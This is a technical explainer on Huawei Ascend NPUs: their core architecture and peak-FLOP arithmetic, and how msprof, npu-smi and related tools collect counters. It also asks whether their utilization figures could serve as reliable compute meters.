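# Performance monitoring on Huawei Ascend NPUs: msprof, npu-smi and their use as compute meters

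## What is an Ascend NPU, and what in it can be counted?

Ascend is a family of processors that the Chinese technology company Huawei designs for artificial intelligence. Huawei calls these chips neural processing units, or NPUs. They train and run neural networks, which most of the world does on Nvidia's graphics processors. Most of this work is multiplying very large matrices.

The first Ascend chip for training, the 910, came out in 2019. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the 910 until United States export controls stopped this in 2020, and Huawei then redesigned the chip so that SMIC could make it in mainland China. The redesigned chip, the 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. The 910C followed, and in March 2026 Huawei began selling a card with the next-generation Ascend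 950PR chip.

Most programmers write in a framework such as PyTorch, and the software underneath turns their model into tasks for the hardware. On Ascend that software is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA. *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019), a Huawei conference presentation on the chip's design, shows CANN between the frameworks and the chip's task scheduler and cores. Programmers who want finer control write individual operations, called "operators", in AscendC, which *ENEC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a C++ programming model within CANN.

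Engineers use two tools to find out why a program is slow or an Ascend chip is hot. msprof is a profiler that reads the chip's counters while a program runs, and npu-smi is a command that prints the state of each device in a machine. In principle, their readings could also be used for compute metering, which means recording how much computing a chip has done in a form that someone other than its owner can rely on. The readings would have to meet a much higher standard for metering than for troubleshooting.

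### One matrix multiplication, step by step

An Ascend chip does its heavy arithmetic in AI Cores. These blocks are identical in design, and each training chip has 20 or more of them. Each AI Core contains three types of compute unit. The Cube unit multiplies matrices. The Vector unit applies one simple operation to a row of numbers at once. The Scalar unit works like a small CPU, running loops, calculating addresses and sending instructions to the other units. Each AI Core also has several small memories, and memory transfer engines (MTEs) that move data in and out of them.

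Huawei's *Tiling Policy Optimization for the Matmul Operator* uses a convenient example: a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers times one of 4,096 × 5,120, with inputs in FP16, the 16-bit floating-point format. Neither matrix comes close to fitting inside a core, so the program has to feed the core in pieces. On the chips of the 910B generation, according to Huawei's *Basic Architecture*, the pieces usually travel like this:

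1. The engine MTE2 copies blocks of both matrices from global memory, the large memory outside the cores, into the core's L1 buffer.
2. MTE1 moves smaller tiles from L1 into two buffers next to the Cube unit, L0A for the left matrix and L0B for the right.
3. The Cube unit multiplies a tile from L0A by a tile from L0B and adds the product to a running total in a third buffer, L0C.
4. Once a block of the answer is complete, a unit with the name FixPipe carries it from L0C to global memory, or back to L1 if another multiplication needs it. It can convert the number format on the way.

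Data for the Vector unit takes a shorter route. MTE2 loads it into the Unified Buffer, the Vector unit reads and writes there, and MTE3 returns the result to global memory.

The Scalar unit sorts instructions into separate queues for the Cube unit, the Vector unit and each transfer engine. These queues run in parallel unless the program makes one wait for another. Each unit therefore has its own busy time, and these times can add up to more than the program's running time.

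It also means that the Cube unit can stand idle while data arrive. *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the balance between computation and memory access for the first generation, which researchers often call the 910A. The chip can do 256 trillion operations per second but fetch only 1.2 trillion bytes in that time, so a program must perform about 213 operations for each byte it loads to keep the Cube unit fully occupied. The figure for Nvidia's A100 is about 153. Many programs do far fewer. When Yang and colleagues ran the language model Qwen3-32B on a 910B2, memory access took 78 to 85% of the time.

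In the original 910, the Cube and Vector units of an AI Core share one Scalar unit. From the 910B on, Huawei splits the AI Core into a Cube core (AIC) and Vector cores (AIVs), each with its own Scalar unit and instruction stream. Huawei takes the number of Cube cores as the number of AI Cores, so the 910B2 has 24 AI Cores. Yang and colleagues count 24 AICs and 48 AIVs in it.

On the 910B and 910C, an AIC and an AIV exchange data through global memory, according to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x*. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x* lists a direct path from L0C to the Unified Buffer among the new features of the 950 generation. The same model may therefore cause quite different amounts of memory traffic on the two generations while doing identical arithmetic, so bytes moved are a poor measure of operations done.

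### Peak speed

In one clock cycle the Cube unit multiplies a 16×16 tile by another 16×16 tile in FP16. The product has 256 entries, and each takes 16 multiplications and 16 additions. That makes 4,096 multiply-adds, or 8,192 floating-point operations (FLOP), since by convention a multiply-add counts as two. The peak speed of the chip's Cube units follows:

**peak FLOP/s = number of Cube cores × 8,192 × clock frequency**

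TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, reports that the first 910 has 32 cores running at 1.0 GHz, for which the formula gives 262 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOPS). Huawei's 2019 figure was 256 TFLOPS, which is 32 cores times a rounded 8 TFLOPS per core.

The example multiplication needs 4,096 × 4,096 × 5,120 multiply-adds, which is about 172 billion FLOP or 21 million Cube steps. A 910B2 with 24 Cube cores at 1.8 GHz peaks at 354 TFLOPS, so it needs at least about 0.49 milliseconds. Real programs take longer, for the reasons above.

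The figure of 8,192 operations per cycle applies only to 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit integers, the Cube unit multiplies a 16×32 tile by a 32×16 tile each cycle, which is twice as many operations. Converting busy cycles into operations therefore requires knowing the number format.

Published peaks for the same chip can differ because some include the Vector units and others don't. For the 910B3, *AscendFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 295 TFLOPS in FP16, while CSET's notes give 313. Both are right. CSET's formula uses 8,704 operations per core per cycle instead of 8,192 because it adds 256 for each of two Vector units. With 20 cores at 1.8 GHz, the smaller number gives 295 TFLOPS and the larger gives 313.

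Huawei left the Vector units out of the 910's peak but included them in the 910B's. The peak of the best model rose from 320 to 400 TFLOPS between the two generations, and CSET attributes a quarter of this apparent improvement to the change in counting.

The Vector share is larger on the 950PR. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on AI hardware, reports from Huawei's white paper that the 28-core version reaches 425 TFLOPS in FP16 and 804 in 8-bit formats, Cube and Vector units together. The Cube unit runs 8-bit formats at twice its FP16 speed. If the Vector contribution is the same in both totals, the difference between them, 379 TFLOPS, is the Cube's FP16 peak, which implies a clock of about 1.65 GHz. Comparing the 8-bit and 4-bit totals gives the same result. So roughly 11% of the advertised FP16 peak comes from the Vector units, which do not multiply matrices. A measured speed given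 as a fraction of peak is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether that peak includes the Vector units.

### One name, several chips

The formula requires a core count, which often can't be determined from the chip's name. CSET found five models of the first 910, with 30 to 32 active cores, and at least four of the 910B, with 20 to 25. Peak throughput within the 910B family ranges from about 280 to 400 TFLOPS. The 950PR has 32 or 28 Cube cores (486 or 425 TFLOPS), and the 950DT has 36, 32 or 28. Huawei advertises an eight-chip 950DT server with 3.40 PFLOPS in FP16, or 425 TFLOPS per chip, compared with 547 TFLOPS for the fastest 950DT.

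The main reason is manufacturing, where only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* in the chip newsletter SemiAnalysis, explain that Huawei therefore sorts both into grades and sells the weaker dies with the weaker stacks. They also suspect that some of the variants in circulation exist only for testing or in simulation.

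Their sample, a 950PR_9579, had 28 Cube cores and 128 GiB of memory. That matches neither version in Lockwood's notes, where the 28-core version has 112 GB. When they ran npu-smi on it, the name field showed only "Ascend950PR".

A user can still work out the number of cores by experiment. Shan and Patel ran increasing numbers of copies of a small memory-reading program at once. The read time rose slowly to 182 nanoseconds at 56 copies, then jumped to 391 at 64. This jump would be expected if 56 Vector cores, two for each of 28 Cube cores, were all occupied and the remaining copies had to wait for a second round.

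The 910C's core count is the hardest to establish. CSET found that Huawei's documents first listed 50 cores for the top model and later listed 24, no more than a 910B has. But Lockwood's notes give up to 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 of these chips, or about 780 TFLOPS each. If that figure is for FP16, it fits 50 cores far better than 24.

Huawei's manuals mostly sort hardware by product series, not by chip. The first-generation chip, the Ascend 910, corresponds to the "Atlas training products". Huawei's *Ascend Product Models* lists the Atlas 300T card in that series, and Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution* (2021) gives the Ascend 910 as the card's processor. The installation guide of Triton-Ascend, a compiler project for these chips, equates the 910C with the Atlas A3 series.

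The Atlas 350 card uses the 950PR chip. Huawei's *GetCurNpuArch* gives the card's architecture number as 3510, and CATLASS, a CANN library, assigns the same number to the 950PR. The 950DT also has this number, so the number alone doesn't identify the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) names the 950PR as the chip on the card.

The evidence for matching the 910B to Atlas A2 is weaker and comes from outside Huawei. You et al., at Shandong University and a laboratory in Jinan, apply Huawei's rules for Atlas A2 products to their 910B3. The 910B's separate Cube and Vector cores are also consistent with Atlas A2, but Atlas A3 has them too.

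| Chip | Name in the manuals | Architecture number | Where the match comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910A | Atlas training products | 1001 | Huawei, brochure and product list |
| 910B | Atlas A2 | 2201 | You and colleagues, not Huawei |
| 910C | Atlas A3 | 2201 | Triton-Ascend |
| 950PR | Atlas 350 | 3510 | CATLASS with Huawei; Tom's Hardware |

Two different Ascend chips have names that differ only by a space. The "Ascend 910 B" is a first-generation model, while the "Ascend 910B" is the second generation. Dropping the space in a spreadsheet merges the two.

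### Counters, profilers, telemetry and meters

A hardware counter is a small register inside the chip that goes up by one whenever a particular event occurs, such as a clock cycle, a cycle in which the Cube unit is busy, or the completion of an instruction. The performance monitoring unit (PMU) is the part of the chip that does this counting. Software finds how many events occurred during a piece of work by reading the register before and after it and subtracting.

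A count of busy cycles can be exact and still overstate the useful work done. Shurygin and Frolov (2026), in *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration*, examine the multiplication of a matrix by a single vector, which a language model performs when it processes one token for one user. The Cube unit still works on 16×16 tiles, so the vector fills one line of the tile and the software pads the rest with zeros. This wastes 15/16 of the unit's capacity, but a counter of busy cycles would still register full activity.

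To remedy this, Shurygin and Frolov moved some of these multiplications to the idle Vector units, which cut the running time of one DeepSeek-V3 operator on a 910B by about 20%. This causes the opposite error, because a tally of Cube activity would miss the operations they moved. A busy Cube unit also doesn't prove that anyone is running a neural network, since You et al. use theirs partly for encryption arithmetic.

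A profiler such as msprof ties counts to one program. It can show how many microseconds an operator kept the Cube unit busy, or that an operator was waiting for data. MindStudio, Huawei's set of development tools, includes a modelling program that compares an operator's theoretical timings with those msprof measured, which is a typical use of a profiler. The person who runs the profiled program decides when to switch the profiler on and keeps the output.

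Device telemetry describes the device as a whole, regardless of which programs are running. The npu-smi queries collected in skills.sh, a third-party guide, return a device's temperature, power draw, memory use, error counts and utilization. An administrator can read these without changing anyone's code, but cannot tell from a utilization percentage which operators ran or in which number format.

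Compute metering needs a total that covers every chip in a cluster over weeks or months, in a unit comparable across manufacturers' hardware. The total must also be credible to someone who does not own the machines and may not trust their owners. To serve as a meter, a profiler would have to run on every job without gaps and with overhead the operator would tolerate, and the operator would have to hand over the results. Telemetry is easier to leave running, but someone must then convert its percentages into operations.

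Suppose a device identified only as "Ascend950PR" shows an average utilization of 50% for one hour. Half of 486 TFLOPS for 3,600 seconds is 8.7 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 28% more than the 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP obtained by assuming the 28-core chip and counting only its Cube units. Both estimates assume that the work was in FP16 and that 50% utilization means half of peak speed. If the percentage measures busy cycles and the chip was multiplying matrices by single vectors for the whole hour, the useful arithmetic was about a sixteenth of either estimate.

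## How does msprof collect data from the chip?

msprof starts a program, records what happens on the Ascend chip and on the host (the ordinary server that sends the chip its work), and writes the results to files when the program ends. Huawei's *Quick Start* shows a complete run from March 2026. The program, train.py, trains the image-recognition model ResNet-50 on 80 random images, and this command profiles it:

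```
msprof --application="python train.py" --output=/home/prof_output
```

The two options give the program to run and the directory for the results. Everything else stays at its default. Going by the defaults in Huawei's *Profiling AI Tasks When They Are Running*, the command is short for this one:

```
msprof --application="python train.py" --output=/home/prof_output \
  --ascendcl=on --task-time=l1 --ai-core=on \
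  --aic-mode=task-based --aic-metrics=PipeUtilization
```

- `--ascendcl=on` records the program's calls to CANN's programming interface, including the time spent copying data between host and chip.
- `--task-time=l1` records when each operator ran and for how long, along with details such as the size of its inputs.
- `--ai-core=on` switches on the hardware counters in the AI Cores.
- `--aic-mode=task-based` takes one set of counter readings per task. A task is a piece of work that the host sends to the chip, usually one operator.
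- `--aic-metrics=PipeUtilization` selects the events to count, in this case the busy time of each unit in the core.

Two other common options are off by default. `--runtime-api=on` records calls to a lower layer of CANN, and `--aicpu=on` records details of operators that run on the AI CPU, a slower processor on the chip that handles work the AI Cores don't support.

### From the counters to a table

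Before the chip starts work, the profiler sends the driver a list of events to count. In the MindStudio source code for a related tool, msprof op, this request contains code numbers for the events, a choice between counting per task and counting at intervals, and a mask that selects the cores. If the chip has separate Cube and Vector cores, each type gets its own list.

While the program runs, the readings leave the chip through numbered channels. Huawei's published driver code (2025) has functions to start a channel, check it for new data, copy the data into a buffer and stop the channel. In msprof op, counter readings and task timings arrive through different channels and go into different files. The profiler also records the program's CANN calls on the host.

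After the program ends, msprof parses these binary records. This step can also happen on another machine, since Huawei's *Developer Guide* describes separate builds of the tool that only collect or only parse. The results go into a new directory whose name starts with PROF_. According to Huawei's *Profile Data File Reference*, the main files are:

- `msprof_*.json`, a timeline with the CANN calls on the host and the operators on the chip. Lines connect each call to the operator it launched.
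- `op_summary_*.csv`, a table of the individual operators with their times, inputs and counter readings.
- `op_statistic_*.csv`, which gives the number of runs and the total time for each type of operator.
- `msprof_*.db`, a database of the parsed results.

For the example matrix multiplication, the row in op_summary would give the operator type, both input shapes, the FP16 format, the number of cores, the duration and the busy time of the Cube unit. The shapes are enough to calculate its 172 billion FLOP without a hardware counter. Input shapes determine the amount of arithmetic for standard operators, but not for custom ones, which a programmer can write to do any amount of work on the same inputs.

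Much of this row is missing at the lower recording level, l0, which Huawei offers because it slows the program less and so gives more accurate times. The table still has each operator's name, start time and duration, but the operator type, shapes and number formats become "N/A", the number of cores becomes 0, and the counter readings are left out. An l0 record alone is therefore not enough to calculate how many operations the chip performed.

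### Per task or at fixed intervals

Task-based collection ties the readings to individual operators, which helps engineers find slow ones. In sample-based collection, msprof reads the counters at a fixed rate of 1 to 100 times per second (100 by default), so each interval lasts at least 10 milliseconds. A 910B2 at peak speed could finish the example multiplication about 20 times in 10 milliseconds, so a sample usually mixes many operators. msprof writes these results to a separate file, ai_core_utilization, with figures for each core and an average over the cores.

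Sampling has the advantage that msprof doesn't need to start the program. Huawei's *Collecting AI processor System Data* explains that an administrator can give msprof a list of devices and a duration of up to 30 days, and it will sample whatever those devices are doing. Sample-based collection is the default in this mode. Over 30 days, msprof would collect 259 million samples per core at 100 Hz, or 2.6 million at 1 Hz.

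The same command can sample memory bandwidth, network traffic and the links between chips, mostly at up to 50 or 100 Hz. The `--instr-profiling` option samples the bandwidth and latency of the AI Cores much more often, every 300 to 30,000 clock cycles. The default interval of 1,000 cycles gives 1.8 million samples per second on a 1.8 GHz chip. This option can't be combined with `--ai-core`, which collects the ordinary counters.

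### Metric groups

An AI Core can count many kinds of events, but only a few at once, so Huawei has sorted them into groups. The user chooses one group per run with `--aic-metrics`.

| Group | What it records | Limits on training chips |
|---|---|---|
| PipeUtilization (default) | Busy time of the Cube, Vector and Scalar units, FixPipe and the transfer engines | None |
| ArithmeticUtilization | Cube and Vector cycles by number format, and operation counts | Atlas 350 lacks the Vector figures |
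| Memory | Read and write speeds of the Unified Buffer, L1, L2 and main memory | Atlas 350 lacks the L2 speeds |
| MemoryL0 | Read and write speeds of L0A, L0B and L0C | Atlas 350 lacks one L0C figure |
| MemoryUB | Speeds between the Unified Buffer and the Vector and Scalar units | None |
| ResourceConflictRatio | Cycles lost when Vector instructions compete for memory banks or busy units | Atlas 350 lacks one figure |
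| L2Cache | Hits and misses in the L2 cache | Manuals disagree about the first 910 |
| MemoryAccess | Kilobytes moved between memories | Only Atlas A2 and A3 |
| PipelineExecuteUtilization | Execution time of the units | None of them; only Atlas 200I/500 A2 |

With the default group, msprof reports how long the Cube unit was busy but not how many operations it performed. The operation counts are in a separate group, ArithmeticUtilization, so a user who wants both has to run the program twice.

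The missing Vector figures on the Atlas 350 are a more serious gap. ArithmeticUtilization can't show how much a program used the Vector units, which supply roughly 11% of the card's advertised FP16 peak.

### Eight counters at a time

Users can also define their own group of up to eight counters, identified by their code numbers. For example, the option `--aic-metrics=Custom:0x49,0x8,0x15` reads three counters. The predefined groups probably have a similar limit, because PipeUtilization covers seven units plus instruction cache misses, which would fill eight counters if each needed one.

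The older manual, Huawei's *Profiling the Ascend AI Processor System*, allows codes from 1 to 110. Reading all 110 would take 14 runs. The current manual raises the limit to about two billion, but many of those codes have no counter and may return 0. A user who doesn't know the codes can't tell whether a 0 means that the counter doesn't exist or that the event never happened.

Combining several runs only works if the program does the same thing each time. A training step repeated on the same data does nearly the same thing. A chatbot service's work depends on what users send, so a ratio between counters from two different hours of traffic may mean very little.

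Eight counters would probably be enough for a compute meter, which mainly needs to measure Cube activity in each number format. But Huawei's *msOpProf Mode User Guide* warns against starting more than one collection task on the same device. If a permanent meter occupied the counters, engineers might have to switch it off whenever they wanted to profile a slow job.

The limit may be slightly higher on newer hardware. The msprof op source code has room for ten events per core type on a chip generation labelled "A5", which is probably the 950. But Huawei's msprof manual still gives a maximum of eight, with no exception for the Atlas 350.

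### msprof op and the simulator

msprof op gets around the limit by running the same operator several times. It is meant for programmers who are tuning a single operator, and by default it examines only the first one that a program launches. Huawei's *MindStudio Ops Profiler Architecture Design Specifications* describes how this "replay" works. The tool saves the contents of memory, runs the operator while counting one set of events, restores the memory and runs it again with the next set. It can collect seven metric groups with one command.

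Before measuring an operator, the tool runs it five times by default, because a very short operator may otherwise finish before the chip has raised its clock speed. The tool also clears the L2 cache, which makes runs comparable but removes data that earlier operators would normally have left there. To keep this data, the user can replay the whole program, collecting one set of events per run.

Replay is unsuitable for production because it multiplies the work, and any total taken during replay would include computation the job didn't need. Huawei also advises limiting each collection to five minutes.

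msprof op has a second mode that runs the operator in a software simulator of the chip. The simulator can show how many cycles each line of code takes and how many registers it uses, which the hardware mode can't. Huawei still considers measurements on real hardware the most reliable source of performance data. For metering, a simulator is no use at all, since it calculates how an operator should behave and doesn't observe what a chip has done.

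### Profilers for running jobs

msprof does not record Python call stacks or the internal data of PyTorch and MindSpore, Huawei's own AI framework. Both frameworks have profilers for this purpose. Huawei's *Profiling Data Collection Guide* (2025), written for reinforcement learning on Ascend, describes three levels of detail. Level 0 covers the application and the execution of operators on the chip, level 1 adds CANN calls and AI Core counters, and level 2 adds lower-level calls and AI CPU data.

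One stage of a training step can produce several terabytes of profiling data, enough to make the parsing fail, so Huawei recommends recording only representative pieces. In one of the guide's examples, the profiler skips one step, warms up for one and records three. Huawei Cloud (2025) also warns that the PyTorch profiler can slow a job enough to distort the measurements, and offers a lighter tool called Service Profiler.

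Programmers can build their own profilers with msPTI, the MindStudio Profiler Tools Interface. It lets a program request records of operators, memory copies and communication between chips, or run its own code before and after certain CANN calls. Huawei's *msPTI Tool* lists the 950, Atlas A3 and Atlas A2 as supported, but not the first-generation training products. On the 910B, the operator records come from Huawei's log channel for the chip's task scheduler. This channel supplies times but not AI Core counters.

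msMonitor, the tool closest to a permanent monitor, builds on msPTI and on a background service called dynolog. Huawei's *MindStudio Monitor* divides it into two functions:

- **npu-monitor** stays on in the background and records how long operators and communication take. By default it reports every 60 seconds, with no time limit.
- **nputrace** starts the PyTorch or MindSpore profiler inside a job that is already running, records a few chosen steps and stops again. The job doesn't have to restart.

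npu-monitor and nputrace can't run at the same time, which Huawei attributes to "low-level resource restrictions". An engineer who notices a slow operator in npu-monitor has to stop monitoring before using nputrace, and this leaves a gap in the long-term record.

The data types in Huawei's *npu-monitor* do not include AI Core counters. The function is also off by default, works only if the user loads the msPTI library before starting the job, and has a filter that keeps only operators with certain names. All of this is convenient for an engineer, but in a meter it would let the owner of the machines decide what to count. Huawei's disclaimer limits msMonitor to debugging and development.

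### The cost of leaving a profiler on

The best measurement of profiling overhead comes from *Accelerating Model Training on Ascend Chips* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025), a study by several Chinese universities, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on eight NPUs took 85.19 seconds per step without profiling and 150.58 seconds with detailed profiling, an increase of 77%. At that rate, a 30-day training run would take 53 days. The paper estimates that profiling a cluster of 10,000 NPUs produces up to several terabytes of data, which could take days to process.

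With a lightweight monitor, the same step took 85.20 seconds, a negligible difference. The monitor records the duration of each step and a few overall figures, such as communication bandwidth and model FLOPs utilization (MFU). MFU is the number of operations per second that the model mathematically needs, divided by the chip's peak rate. Measuring MFU can add little overhead because the number of operations can be calculated from the model's design and the amount of data, without counting anything on the chip. But an outsider would have to trust the operator's description of the model.

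Zhou and colleagues use the monitor to find slow steps and devices, and profile only those in detail. Training a 7-billion-parameter Bloom model took 1,000 seconds with this method, compared with 1,300 seconds when everything was profiled in detail. For a 230-billion-parameter PanGu model on 128 NPUs, the time fell from 120 to 102 minutes.

The 77% overhead includes recording host activity, communication and the timeline of every operator, as well as collecting the counters. The study doesn't report the overhead of each separately. Reading a few counters once per second could add far less overhead.

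That makes sample-based msprof the most interesting candidate for continuous use. It covers a whole device, needs no changes to the job and reads the AI Core counters, which npu-monitor does not. But Huawei's manual gives no overhead figure, so someone would first have to measure the overhead on a production cluster. An administrator must also restart the collection every month because of the 30-day limit, and msprof parses the data only after a collection ends. For now, the monitors with the best case for continuous use record durations and overall speed, while the tools that show what each operator computed are practical only for short periods.

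## What do the AI Core and Cube utilization figures mean?

msprof and its companion tools report five figures that a reader could take to mean "how busy the chip was". For a single operator they can differ by a factor of four or more, because they measure different things: how long the cores had work, how long the Cube unit ran, or how much arithmetic the program needed.

| Figure | Formula | What 100% means |
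|---|---|---|
| AI Core utilization (sampled) | cycles with a task / all cycles in the sampling period | The core had a task the whole time |
| mac_ratio | Cube cycles / total_cycles | The Cube unit ran for as long as the task was on the core |
| cube_utilization | total_cycles / (freq × core_num × task_duration) | Every core had a share of the task from start to finish |
| "Cube utilization rate in the model" | time in operators where the Cube unit is the busiest unit / time in all operators | The Cube unit was the busiest unit in every operator |
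| MFU | FLOPs / (kernel duration × peak FLOP/s) | The program did useful arithmetic at peak speed |

### How long the cores had work

An operator runs as a number of blocks, normally one per core. Huawei defines `total_cycles` as the sum of the execution cycles of all these blocks. Chips with separate Cube and Vector cores have two totals, `aic_total_cycles` for the Cube cores and `aiv_total_cycles` for the Vector cores.

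According to Huawei's *ai_core_utilization (AI Core Instruction Proportion)*, the count starts when a core executes its first instruction for the operator and ends when the last one completes. It includes every cycle in between, even those in which the core only waits for data.

The sampled AI Core utilization is the share of a sampling period that such cycles fill. At the default of 100 samples per second, a core with a 1.8 GHz clock has 18 million cycles per period. If tasks fill 13.5 million of them, the core's utilization is 75%. A program that used the cores only to move data around could reach 100% without multiplying a single matrix. (npu-smi also prints an AI Core percentage, but it doesn't have to follow the same definition.)

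### How long the Cube unit ran

`mac_ratio` (MAC stands for multiply-accumulate) is more informative. It is the fraction of a task's total cycles in which the core was executing Cube instructions. The default metric group has matching ratios for the core's other units.

The mac_ratio excludes time when the core has no task. A chip that worked for one minute and then sat idle for an hour could still show a mac_ratio of 0.9. The share of all clock cycles in which the Cube unit ran is mac_ratio multiplied by the share of time in which the core had a task. With a sampled utilization of 75% and a mac_ratio of 0.4, this would be 30%, provided that "total cycles" means the same in sampled mode as for a single task.

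Averages of mac_ratio can also mislead. The file of sampled results has one row per core and a final row with the average. In the code that Huawei (2025) published for this file, the average is an unweighted mean over the cores. Suppose one core has a ratio of 0.9 over 1 million cycles and another has 0.1 over 100 million. The file would show an average of 0.5, although the Cube units ran for 11% of the cycles. The load is rarely that uneven, but combining ratios across operators or chips correctly requires weighting each one by its total cycles. For operation counts, the average row gives the mean per core, so the chip's total is that mean times the number of cores.

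msprof combines some of these ratios into a warning sign for slow memory:

**memory_bound = mte2_ratio / max(mac_ratio, vec_ratio)**

MTE2 is the engine that brings data into the core from global memory. A memory_bound value above 1 means that loading took longer than computing. Huawei's statement that the core then spends most of its time on memory transfers is too strong. With an mte2_ratio of 0.2 and a mac_ratio of 0.1, memory_bound is 2, although MTE2 was active for only a fifth of the time. Most of an operator's time can go to something else, such as the Scalar unit.

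### cube_utilization does not measure the Cube unit

The msprof manual describes `cube_utilization` as a check on whether the number of Cube operations per unit of time reaches the theoretical limit. The closer the value is to 100%, the closer the operator is supposed to be to that limit. But Huawei follows this description with a formula that measures something else:

**cube_utilization = total_cycles / (freq × core_num × task_duration)**

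The formula divides the number of clock cycles in which a core had a block of the task by the total number of cycles across all cores while the task lasts. It does not take Cube instructions into account, so an operator whose Cube unit idles for 95% of the time can score as high as one whose Cube unit never stops, as long as both keep all the cores occupied. On the first 910, where the Cube and Vector units share a core, the formula would give a high value even for an operator that uses only the Vector unit.

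The same table also reports `aicore_time`, the time a task would take if all its blocks started together and ran equally long. When an operator has one block on every core, this equals total_cycles / (freq × core_num). In that case, `cube_utilization` is `aicore_time` divided by the task's duration, and neither of these times depends on what the cores were doing.

A low cube_utilization can point to a poor division of the work. For example, an operator divided into 12 blocks can't get above 50% on a chip with 24 cores. Blocks of unequal length also lower the value, because some cores finish early. Scheduling lowers it too, because the task duration includes the time for sending the task to the cores and reporting its completion. If a short operator runs for 10 microseconds and scheduling adds 5, its cube_utilization can't exceed 67%. The formula also uses a fixed clock frequency, so a clock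 change during the task distorts the result.

To find out how much of the time the Cube units really ran, one can multiply the two figures:

**share of Cube time used = cube_utilization × mac_ratio**

total_cycles cancels out, which leaves Cube cycles divided by all the cycles available. Both figures belong to the default metric group, so a single run of msprof supplies them. On chips with separate cores, both have to refer to the Cube cores.

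### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an FP16 operator takes 1 millisecond on a chip with 20 cores and a 1.8 GHz clock. Its blocks occupy the cores for 32.4 million cycles in total, its mac_ratio is 0.5, and padding fills half of each matrix tile.

| Quantity | Core cycles | Share of the maximum | FLOP at 8,192 per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available on all cores | 36 million | 100% | 295 billion |
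| Cores had a block (cube_utilization) | 32.4 million | 90% | n/a |
| Cube unit ran | 16.2 million | 45% | 133 billion |
| Cube unit did useful work | equivalent to 8.1 million | 22.5% | 66 billion |

For this operator, the Cube units reach at most 45% of their peak, and only if they finish a full tile product in every cycle in which they run. Excluding padding, the limit is 22.5%. A reader relying on the manual's description would wrongly conclude that the operator runs at 90% of the theoretical limit.

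An engineer who knows all this can work around the confusing name, but in compute metering the error would be large and hard to correct afterwards. If an inspector received only the 90% figure, the number of useful operations could be anywhere from zero to 265 billion.

### A second "Cube utilization"

msprof's published source code contains another figure with nearly the same name. It belongs to a summary that helps users tune their programs and reads "Cube utilization rate in the model". The code from Huawei (2025) calculates it in three steps:

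1. For each operator, it compares the ratios of the Cube unit, the Vector unit, the Scalar unit and the transfer engines, and picks the highest.
2. It assigns the operator's whole duration to the winner.
3. It divides the time assigned to the Cube unit by the total time of all the operators it has sorted in this way. Operators on the AI CPU don't count.

This method can produce a rate far from the Cube unit's average ratio. In an invented example, one operator lasts 30 microseconds, with a Cube ratio of 0.45 and a ratio of 0.40 for the busiest transfer engine. Another lasts 70 microseconds, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.85. The summary would show a Cube utilization rate of 0.3, because the Cube ratio is the higher of the two only in the shorter operator, although the average Cube ratio weighted by duration is about 0.7. If the transfer engine's ratio in the longer operator fell from 0.85 to 0.75,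 the rate would jump to 1, even though the Cube unit would be doing the same work.

An engineer can use the rate to decide which kind of unit to look at first. It doesn't measure computation, and combining it with cube_utilization would make no sense.

### Does cube_fops count operations?

The `cube_fops` field, in the ArithmeticUtilization metric group, is the closest thing to a ready-made compute meter in the msprof output. Huawei defines it as the floating-point operations of the Cube type and suggests using it to measure a model's complexity. A corresponding field, `vector_fops`, covers the Vector units.

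The definition leaves open whether the hardware counts operations or msprof calculates them from something else, such as cycles. It should be possible to find out from the source code of Huawei's *MindStudio Profiler* (2025), which has been public since 30 December 2025 and includes the part that parses the results.

The parsing code from Huawei (2025) stores the raw counts of each hardware event in a table, next to the task's cycles, its number of blocks and the number of cores. It then builds the columns for the chosen metric group from a configured list. The columns for operation counts are not in this list, and a separate class, CalculateAiCoreData, adds them afterwards. So msprof probably derives cube_fops from other readings, and the chip probably has no register that counts operations.

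Neither the manuals nor the code that calls this class gives the formula for cube_fops, so it is unclear whether the value is a cycle count multiplied by a constant, or how it accounts for padding and number formats.

The simplest method would be to multiply the FP16 cycles by 8,192 and the INT8 cycles by 16,384. ArithmeticUtilization contains the ratios this requires, `mac_fp16_ratio` and `mac_int8_ratio`. In the worked example, this method would give 133 billion FLOP, twice the useful amount, because a padded tile takes as many cycles as a full one.

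The two ratios are for FP16 and INT8, but many models train in BF16, a different 16-bit format, and some operators use FP32 or HF32, a less precise variant of FP32. The manual doesn't explain how msprof counts cycles in these other formats. If msprof leaves them out, cube_fops could be far too low for an ordinary training run. If it treats FP32 cycles as FP16 cycles, the figure could be too high, since multiplying 32-bit numbers usually takes more cycles than multiplying 16-bit ones. It is also unclear whether cube_fops, a field for "floating-point operations", includes 8-bit integer work.

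A short test could answer most of this. Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a single vector takes 33.6 million FLOP. With the vector padded to 16 lines, the Cube unit performs 537 million. If cube_fops shows the larger number, it includes padding. A mac_ratio above zero would confirm that the Cube unit was used, since the software may run such a small multiplication on the Vector units instead. Running one large multiplication in FP16, BF16, FP32 and INT8 would show how each format is counted.

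An operation count should include padding if it is meant to measure what the hardware executed, but not if it is meant to measure what the model needed. A reply in the forum thread *Why the Compute Throughput's value is different from the actual Performance* describes the operation counts in recent versions of Nvidia's kernel profiler as the first kind ("architectural", not "model"). Huawei's manuals don't specify which kind cube_fops is.

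### Instruction counts

msprof op, which Huawei also calls msOpProf, can count Cube instructions as well. Huawei's *msopprof Profile Data* lists a total and separate counts for floating-point and integer instructions. It gives these figures for each core, so a programmer can also see whether some cores did more than others.

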